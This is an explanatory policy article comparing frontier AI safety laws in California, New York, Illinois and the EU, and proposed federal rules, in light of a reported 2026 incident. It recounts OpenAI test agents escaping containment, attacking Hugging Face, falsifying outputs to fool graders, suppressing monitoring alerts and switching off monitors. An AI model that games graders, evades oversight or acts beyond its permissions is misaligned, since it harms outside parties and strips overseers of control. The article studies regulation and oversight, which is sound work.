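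An evaluator could also leave the decision to a regulator, if the regulator receives the findings and has the authority to act on them. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would make part of this compulsory. Evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large frontier developers every six months and verify that they are reducing catastrophic risks. Illinois has already gone further than California by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

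## Which laws already bind the companies?

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require auditors to check whether a company followed its own safety framework. They won't have to judge whether the framework was any good. Most current AI law similarly requires companies to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, rather than meet a standard written by someone else.

Suppose a company's framework promises that a person will review every urgent alert within an hour. If the law requires companies to follow their frameworks, the company breaks the law by taking two hours. If the framework promises only to review alerts "as appropriate", the same delay is probably legal. If an outside standard required review within an hour, the delay would violate that standard whatever the framework said.

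Laws of this kind turn voluntary promises into binding ones, which is a real change. They also give companies a reason to promise less.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), so it was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

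The main duties in *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, apply to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security, incident response and the risks of internal use, but it chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself.

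A company covered by SB 53 must follow its published safety framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law therefore allows a company to abandon a promise openly but makes it risky to do so secretly. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development less than eight weeks after the law took effect, which was allowed as long as it published the new version and its reasons on time.

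Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This partly answers Helen Toner's complaint that governments look only at released models. However, the company makes the assessment, the public can't see the summary, and the law gives the office no power to reject it.

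A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A company that fails to report, makes a materially misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

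Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. Amendments lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and limited some types of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An earlier version also required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law has no audit requirement.

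Under SB 53, employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a serious danger to the attorney general without the company's approval, and the company must not punish them for it. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Illinois follow California

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed to change it considerably to align it with California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

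The amended law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same large developers and requires the same kind of framework, but makes some useful additions. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules, including new reporting requirements, without waiting for the legislature. The attorney general enforces the law in court, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

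New York also prohibits large developers from building or operating frontier models in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement doesn't amount to a licence. A company that doesn't file it can be charged $1,000 a day, which is probably a small sum for many of these companies.

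Illinois signed its own law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents started the message board that led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The law sets the same 72-hour reporting deadline as New York's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

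The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies don't need a framework or an audit until a year later. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

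These rules would prevent the worst abuses in Gujarat's old system, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Even if this year's fee is fixed, a lenient auditor might expect to be hired again next year. In Gujarat, the engineers repeated a sample of the auditors' checks, but the law doesn't provide for anyone to do this.

The audit should still be valuable, because it must assess in detail the company's internal controls and whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. Before July, OpenAI had no agreed rule on who had to stop a test when a monitor raised an alarm, and an auditor could reasonably have asked about this.

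Illinois has also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. An engineer who learned by accident that a monitor was off would have this protection even if safety wasn't part of their job.

### The EU's more demanding law

The EU AI Act goes further than the American laws because it requires companies to reduce risks, regardless of what they have promised. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act applies regardless of a company's revenue.

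The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework, decide how much risk they will accept and send a report on each new model to the Commission's AI Office. So the companies still write much of the detail, but they have to defend it to a regulator that can disagree.

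The code also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident. A signatory has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

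In the earlier example, only a penalty of at least $250 million would have deterred the company from skipping a safeguard. The EU's maximum fine reaches that amount once a company's turnover is about $8.3 billion. No fine for a single violation under the three state laws comes close.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
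| Who has the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers with models above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework, with an annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Two to fifteen days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
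| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office handles disclosure statements | Attorney general; the state's emergency agency handles disclosure statements |

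### Would these laws have covered the July attack?

Even if all four laws had been fully in force in July 2026, none of the state laws would have specified how OpenAI should build a sandbox or when it should stop a test. OpenAI would have had to take precautions against the attack only where its own framework committed it to them. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for a model rated Critical, and OpenAI hadn't given the research model that rating.

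Even the duty to report is doubtful. The three states use almost identical definitions of a critical safety incident, with four possible grounds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Developers lose control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

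Nobody died or was injured in the July attack, so the grounds concerning stolen weights and loss of control don't apply. These laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The known damage to Hugging Face was far below these thresholds.

The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception. Some agents falsified commands or outputs to fool the grader they expected, which would have been one of OpenAI's own checks. The laws exclude evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so that exclusion probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get a passing score and showed little sign of trying to deceive people, or that the deception didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A cautious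 lawyer would probably advise OpenAI to report the attack, though another could reasonably argue that the laws don't require it.

Outsiders can't check what OpenAI did under California's law, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records act. The state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027.

The length of the reporting deadline could have mattered. After its package server crashed late on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken it over. If the takeover had counted as a critical safety incident, and OpenAI had recognised it as one on 5 July, New York and Illinois would have required a report by 8 July, two days before an agent found working Hugging Face logins. California would have required one by 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

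But the takeover was even less likely to count than the attack, because it harmed nobody outside OpenAI. New York's original act would have been more likely to cover it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that a reportable "safety incident" then included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event suggested the model could cause critical harm. Legislators replaced this with California's narrower definition four months before the attack.

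None of the three laws gives a state agency the power to halt a test, so a report on 8 July would have helped only if an official had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to act.

In Europe, OpenAI's duties would have depended largely on which model was involved. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it probably wouldn't have covered the unreleased research model that most of the attackers used. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release while the agents were still loose. Assuming OpenAI also offered that model in Europe, it would have had to mitigate the model's systemic risks and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved.

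| Law | Did OpenAI have to prevent the attack? | Did it have to report the attack? | Could it face a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly, for GPT-5.6 Sol after its release; probably not for the research model | Probably, for GPT-5.6 Sol's part, within five days | Yes, if it failed to mitigate the risks of a model on the market |
| California SB 53 | Only as far as its own framework required | Arguably, within 15 days | Only for a broken framework, a missed report or a misleading statement |
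| New York RAISE Act | Only as far as its own framework required | Arguably, within 72 hours | On the same grounds as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only as far as its own framework required, but an auditor might have found the weakness | Arguably, within 72 hours | On the same grounds, or for having no audit |

### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, this was the first suit by a state over the AI cyberattacks. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI, but not SB 53.

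The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed their safeguards and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. For the nuisance claim, he has to show that OpenAI's conduct affected a community or a considerable number of people. In his view, unsafe testing puts so many people and organisations at risk that its benefits to society can't justify it.

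Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a forbidden web page. Others were more serious. Bonta alleges that in June OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites.

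He also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press story *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), published by Broadband Breakfast. If those agents used deception, that discovery fits SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident better than the Hugging Face attack does.

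The 80 incidents also weaken the argument that the definition should stay narrow so that companies don't overwhelm a small state office with reports of every odd thing a model did. Legislators have good reason to worry about that, but an office could easily read 80 reports from a leading developer, and it might have noticed a pattern before July.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new system for disclosing misconduct by its models. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations, which supports his point about the wider industry. But the suit also concerns what OpenAI told the public about its own testing, and accidents at other companies don't affect whether those statements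 were true.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company in the autumn. His office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to. No court has ruled on any of the claims yet.

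### Why the old laws may be stronger

Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of deceptive messages or the number of people misled. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A penalty near that figure is unlikely, because judges have discretion over the final amount and Bonta would first have to prove the deception.

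He also wants the judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. If he wins, the court could order OpenAI to contain its agents more strictly than its own safety framework requires.

That would be a standard set from outside, but a judge would write it for one company after an accident. Other developers could learn from the order but wouldn't have to follow it. A judge also has to rely on the evidence the two sides present, and may have no engineers to say whether a particular network filter is good enough. Lawsuits are also slow, and OpenAI could easily release another model before the court has decided which documents the company must hand over.

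The case may be most useful for the facts it reveals. OpenAI chose what to disclose in its August report and set the limits of METR and Redwood's investigation, but in a lawsuit the state can ask a judge to compel documents and testimony. Employees who knew about the 27 June alert could have to explain under oath why they let the test continue.

Other authorities have also started by asking questions. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, has an inquiry into the leading developers underway. EU enforcement has begun with requests for information. These inquiries can lead to penalties, but for now they mainly help officials find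 out what happened.

### Federal guidance without a duty to follow it

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to have a safety framework. The government has instead used Executive Order 14409 and a set of voluntary practices. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't by itself create fines for private companies.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the practices on 16 October. The practices define "control incident", a term none of the three state laws uses. A common definition could make reports from different companies easier to compare, and New York's new office could borrow from it when writing its rules.

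For now, a company that ignores the practices faces no penalty under them. If they had existed in July, OpenAI would have had better guidance on what to count as an incident, but no new duty to prevent the attack or report it. The practices could still gain some legal force through California's SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. A company that promises to follow the October practices can then be penalized in California for breaking that promise, though it can also choose not to make it.

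## What would standards set by the state require?

A binding standard would apply to a company whether or not the company's own framework mentioned it. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would let officials decide how much protection a dangerous model needs. Some would also let officials stop a company that hasn't provided that protection.

Some of these proposals would keep the companies' frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set binding standards for each developer's framework. Its *Governing Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that officials revise the standards in cycles and that government examiners check whether developers meet them. Each company would still write its own framework, but if it promised only to review urgent alerts "as appropriate", an examiner could find that inadequate.

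Other proposals would make a company's safety framework largely unnecessary. If the government decides how dangerous a model is and lists the safeguards it needs, the company's own thresholds hardly matter.

### California's recommendations

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend tougher rules, some of which had been in the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released the resulting 85-page report in Washington on 18 November and called it "a template" for federal regulation, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reported.

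The main recommendation summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) is that the state should set baseline safety standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The summary also lists emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. None of this is law, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December.

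Licensed evaluators would turn the standards into test procedures and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state already plans to approve such organisations, but no company has to use one. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke an evaluator's licence, and that the report suggests officials might assign evaluators to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Having the state assign auditors would reduce that pressure, as it did in Gujarat.

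The shutdown power is meant for emergencies. A company would first have to prepare a plan with its cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. If something went wrong, the company would have to contain it, and the state would step in only if the company couldn't or wouldn't do so.

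To issue an order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect at once, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to lift the order when the immediate danger had passed.

This power probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible until the attack was over, so nobody could have asked for an order in time.

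The report's less dramatic recommendation could have done more. It would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and cover more incidents in which a company loses control of a model. If OpenAI had recognised the takeover of its package server as such an incident on 5 July, its report would have been due on 7 July, the day it restarted its cyber evaluations. Officials would have had very little time to object before agents reached the internet again, but under the current rules they would have had none.

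The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement is harder to design. Newsom's office describes the danger as a model designing its successor "without human input". A company could avoid a rule written in those words by having an employee approve each step without reading it. But a rule against all AI help in developing models would also cover an engineer who asks a model to fix a bug.

California's report suggests that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That would at least give regulators a quantity to limit, although companies would need to count it the same way.

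### A common scale of danger

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned plan for federal regulation, would first have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would follow the way the US government already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months.

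Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and review the models' safeguards as the companies build them. The Pentagon similarly stations staff in its contractors' factories. The examiners would deal only with national security and would have no say over business decisions or what a chatbot may talk about.

The liability section is much narrower. It covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where a company could be liable if it knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented what its system could do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not doing military work, so it would not have applied. CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wants to go further and make companies liable for any harm they do, including when a model gets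 onto the internet by itself.

The plan doesn't specify how many hazard levels there should be. It also doesn't give the examiners the power to refuse a release, even if they find that a model lacks the required safeguards.

### One model goes through the system

Suppose the government adopts four levels and gives its examiners the missing power. The levels and the numbers below are invented.

| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards required |
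|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives little dangerous help beyond what people can already find | Ordinary security and incident reports |
| 2 | Helps a trained person cause serious harm faster | Filters on requests and records of who used the model |
| 3 | Carries out most of a serious attack with some human guidance | Restricted network access, monitoring of every agent and a tested shutdown |
| 4 | Carries out a serious attack without human help | Level 3 safeguards, plus permission before further training or any internal use |

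A company has partly trained a model called Kestrel. Tests put it at level 1 for weapons, level 3 for cyberattacks and level 2 for loss of control. Its overall level is the highest of these, 3, rather than the average, 2, because a low score for weapons doesn't protect anyone from its cyberattacks.

The examiners repeat some of the tests and make the final judgment, which the company's managers would have made under its own framework. If the evidence falls between two levels, the examiners follow the government's rules on which to choose.

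Level 3 requires monitoring, and the standard says the monitor must catch more than 95% of attempts to escape. The examiners stage n attempts. If the monitor really caught only 95%, the chance that it would catch all n is:

0.95^n

For 59 attempts, this is just under 5%, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that the monitor meets the standard. If the standard were 99%, the examiners would need 299 attempts for similar confidence. A stricter standard can therefore make the examination much more expensive, even if the monitor is already good enough.

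Kestrel's monitor misses six of the 59 attempts, and the examiners refuse permission to release the model. The company improves the monitor and asks for another test. The examiners need to use new attempts each time. They also need to limit the number of retests, because a monitor that catches only 95% of attempts has about a 39% chance of a perfect score in at least one of ten tests.

The staged attempts also have to resemble what Kestrel would really do. If the examiners forget about DNS, as OpenAI did, Kestrel could pass and still have a way out.

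One bill, the American AI Security Act, shows how the refusal might work. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

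But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This rule protects companies from endless delay, but an agency with too few staff could let a dangerous model through by being late. Under Britain's offshore rules, an operator would have to keep waiting.

### Permission before training

A licence could apply much earlier. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes three tiers of licence. Developers would need one of these to train a model using more than 10^25 operations. They would have to show how they planned to reduce the risks and how they would shut down a system that proved too dangerous.

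Data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need a separate licence. One data centre running at exactly that speed would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the training threshold, while thirty working together would take about 39 days. Licensing fairly small centres would therefore make it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by splitting a large training run between them.

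Before a model is trained, a regulator can check the sandbox, the monitors and who has authority to stop the run, even though it can't yet classify the model. An application for a training licence would therefore look a lot like the safety cases that OpenAI now requires internally, except that someone outside OpenAI would have to approve it.

The Trump administration has ruled out such a system for now. The president's June 2026 executive order says its voluntary testing arrangement doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or permits. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the order, still thinks it is "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", as quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

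### What is before Congress

By late November, Congress had several bills to choose from but had passed none of them.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system | Introduced in July; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act | Require disclosure, incident reports and outside audits | Introduced in the House; its sponsors are still discussing changes |
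| American AI Security Act | Require an NSA review before release | Introduced on 10 November; in two House committees |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Create a federal AI department, suspend advanced development until it sets safety requirements, and ban superintelligence | Sanders plans to revive it in January |

The Kill Switch Act has the largest penalties, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test with an unreleased model. The bill might not have applied to that breach, even though Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

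The June draft of the Great American AI Act went further than Illinois' audit law because its licensed auditors would also have judged whether a company's measures were adequate. The draft would not have required companies to follow the auditors' advice, but an aide to Representative Lori Trahan told Transformer that the introduced bill would. If so, a company would still write its own framework, but an auditor could overrule it.

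The trade-off was a three-year ban on most state laws about developing AI models. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from adding requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which would block much of what California now recommends. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but the bill's text hasn't changed.

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants a single federal law that overrides the states' rules, because he thinks a patchwork is costly and confusing. He was responding to a set of principles from Senator Maria Cantwell that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). ARI (2026) and other groups instead asked Senate leaders, in a letter, for a federal minimum that states can exceed. A single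 rulebook would be simpler, but Congress has passed no frontier safety law, and a weak one could cancel stronger state laws that already exist.

Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. To pass a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11, and up to 40 Republicans in the House. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Sanders's bill is very unlikely to win enough Republican votes. It would let the government break up companies and send executives to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented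 threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### OpenAI asks for rules

In September, OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later proposed that governments require developers, and the services that host models, to secure the systems they control. It also recommended that public bodies test models before release.

This is a real concession from a company that still makes these decisions for itself, but a limited one. In its June blueprint, OpenAI wanted a federal body to carry out mandatory evaluations but not to have the power to "approve or block deployments". If that is still its position, a government tester could find that Kestrel's monitor didn't work, and the company could still release Kestrel the next day. The finding might embarrass the company or help someone sue it, but the company would still set its own standard for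 release.

OpenAI also has a selfish reason to want common rules, since they would bind its rivals too, but that doesn't make the rules bad.

### Do officials know enough?

Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's current law deliberately relies on their expertise.

In its comments on OpenAI's June blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects more specifically that the most important requirements depend on things that don't exist yet, including ways of measuring loss of control and enough qualified assessors. It expects these to take several years to build, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to publish hazard levels for AI within six months.

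The October practices suggest that officials can write good rules for some parts of the problem. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the officials advise companies to use disposable infrastructure where possible, to let agents reach only approved parts of the network through a monitored gateway, and to have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails. This advice is very relevant to OpenAI, whose agents used a permanent shared server and whose automatic stop didn't work in September. The officials had the benefit of hindsight, but ordinary safety rules often come from accidents, and a regulator doesn't have to be the first to discover a danger to make everyone guard against it.

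Governments also have information that companies don't. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers can't replace government reviews because they lack the security clearances. An agency that studies foreign weapons programmes may be better at judging whether a model's advice would help such a programme.

So regulators could reasonably begin with rules on containment, record-keeping and who can stop a test, and treat the hazard levels as provisional, because they will probably be wrong in places at first. The companies' own thresholds have also been wrong in places, and each company has been free to correct its mistakes in its own favour.

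### What happens when the rules age?

*Trust but Verify* describes an evidence dilemma. If legislators act too soon, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, harm may occur before they act.

A badly chosen threshold can go out of date as technology improves. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $120 million today would cost $60 million in two years. The law would no longer cover the resulting model, although it would be just as dangerous. A threshold based on the number of computing operations would still cover that model, but not an equally capable one trained with a more efficient method.

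Hazard levels should last longer than tests and safeguards because they describe what a model can do. "Carries out a serious attack without human help" will mean much the same in five years, however developers train their models. Tests and safeguards will need frequent changes, so it makes sense for a law to set the purpose of the levels and let an agency update the details. The agency should also have to publish its reasons for any change, because officials, like companies, can quietly weaken a standard.

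### Who can afford to comply?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Large companies may welcome expensive rules if smaller rivals can't afford them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

Most current proposals try to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. The Kill Switch Act generally applies only if a system earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. California's position is less clear, because Newsom's summary says the baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", while UA.News reports that they would apply to major developers. The legislature should choose the second version, or at least make the duties depend on a model's hazard level. If duties depended on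 hazard level, a start-up with a harmless model would have to do very little, but one with a level 4 model would need serious protection however small it was.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because anyone can download their weights, run them privately and remove the safeguards. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* notes that critics of California's vetoed 2024 bill feared it would crush open-source AI. A level 3 rule that every agent needs a monitor would effectively ban open-weight models at that level, because the developer can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer. The developer can't shut that copy down either, and models already running on outside servers would be hard to stop, according to California's report.

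That would be a real loss to researchers and small businesses. But the computer scientist Stephen Casper expects that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Exempting open models would therefore leave out some of the most dangerous cases. A developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so it is reasonable to require the hazard test before publication and leave low-level models alone.

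Capture can also happen when people move between regulators and the companies they oversee. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group whose 2025 report helped shape California's current law, and he co-wrote *Trust but Verify*. He is also Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. This is not improper, and his expertise is useful, but the field is so small that a regulator would often have to hire from the companies it regulates or lose staff to them. ARI wants government examiners to do the checking until the market of private verifiers is strong enough to resist capture.

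These are good reasons to design a regulator carefully, but weaker reasons to keep the present system, because companies that write their own safety standards already have as much control over them as they could gain by capturing a regulator.

### Would developers leave?

California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Some might threaten to move if the state adopted strict rules. A company can change its legal address fairly easily, but moving its researchers is much harder. A law can also apply to every model sold in a jurisdiction, as the EU's does, so a company that left would still have to comply unless it stopped selling there.

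Rules on training are easier to escape, because a company could train its models in a country without examiners. California's examiners might then not see the models until release, and a badly contained agent could attack Californian computers from anywhere. This is a good argument for federal rules and agreements between countries, although neither will be quick.

The more common worry in Washington is that China would catch up. Transformer reported in June that Neo Research, an Asian safety group, had found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier. A 60-day review would use up a large part of that lead if the developer had to stop work while it waited. If the developer could keep training its next model, each release would arrive about two months later, but the delays wouldn't accumulate. A suspension with no end date, as in Sanders's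 bill, would put the lead at far greater risk, because a rival abroad could keep catching up for as long as the suspension lasted.

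## Does the research behind the frameworks need to change?

A rule that a monitor must catch 95% of escape attempts is only as good as the staged attempts used to check it. Companies have the same problem when they put this requirement in their own frameworks, so moving the decision to the state doesn't solve it.

*We have no science of safe AI*, a summary from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls safe AI an unsolved scientific problem and says that current methods often suppress dangerous abilities without removing them. Other critics are more specific about what should change. They want researchers to test groups of agents and whole organisations, account for models that recognise when they are being tested, change what training rewards, or build systems that can be proved safe.

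### Groups of agents and the organisations around them

According to Antena 3, Stuart Russell said his main worry about the Hugging Face attack was that a thousand communicating agents did things no single agent could have done.

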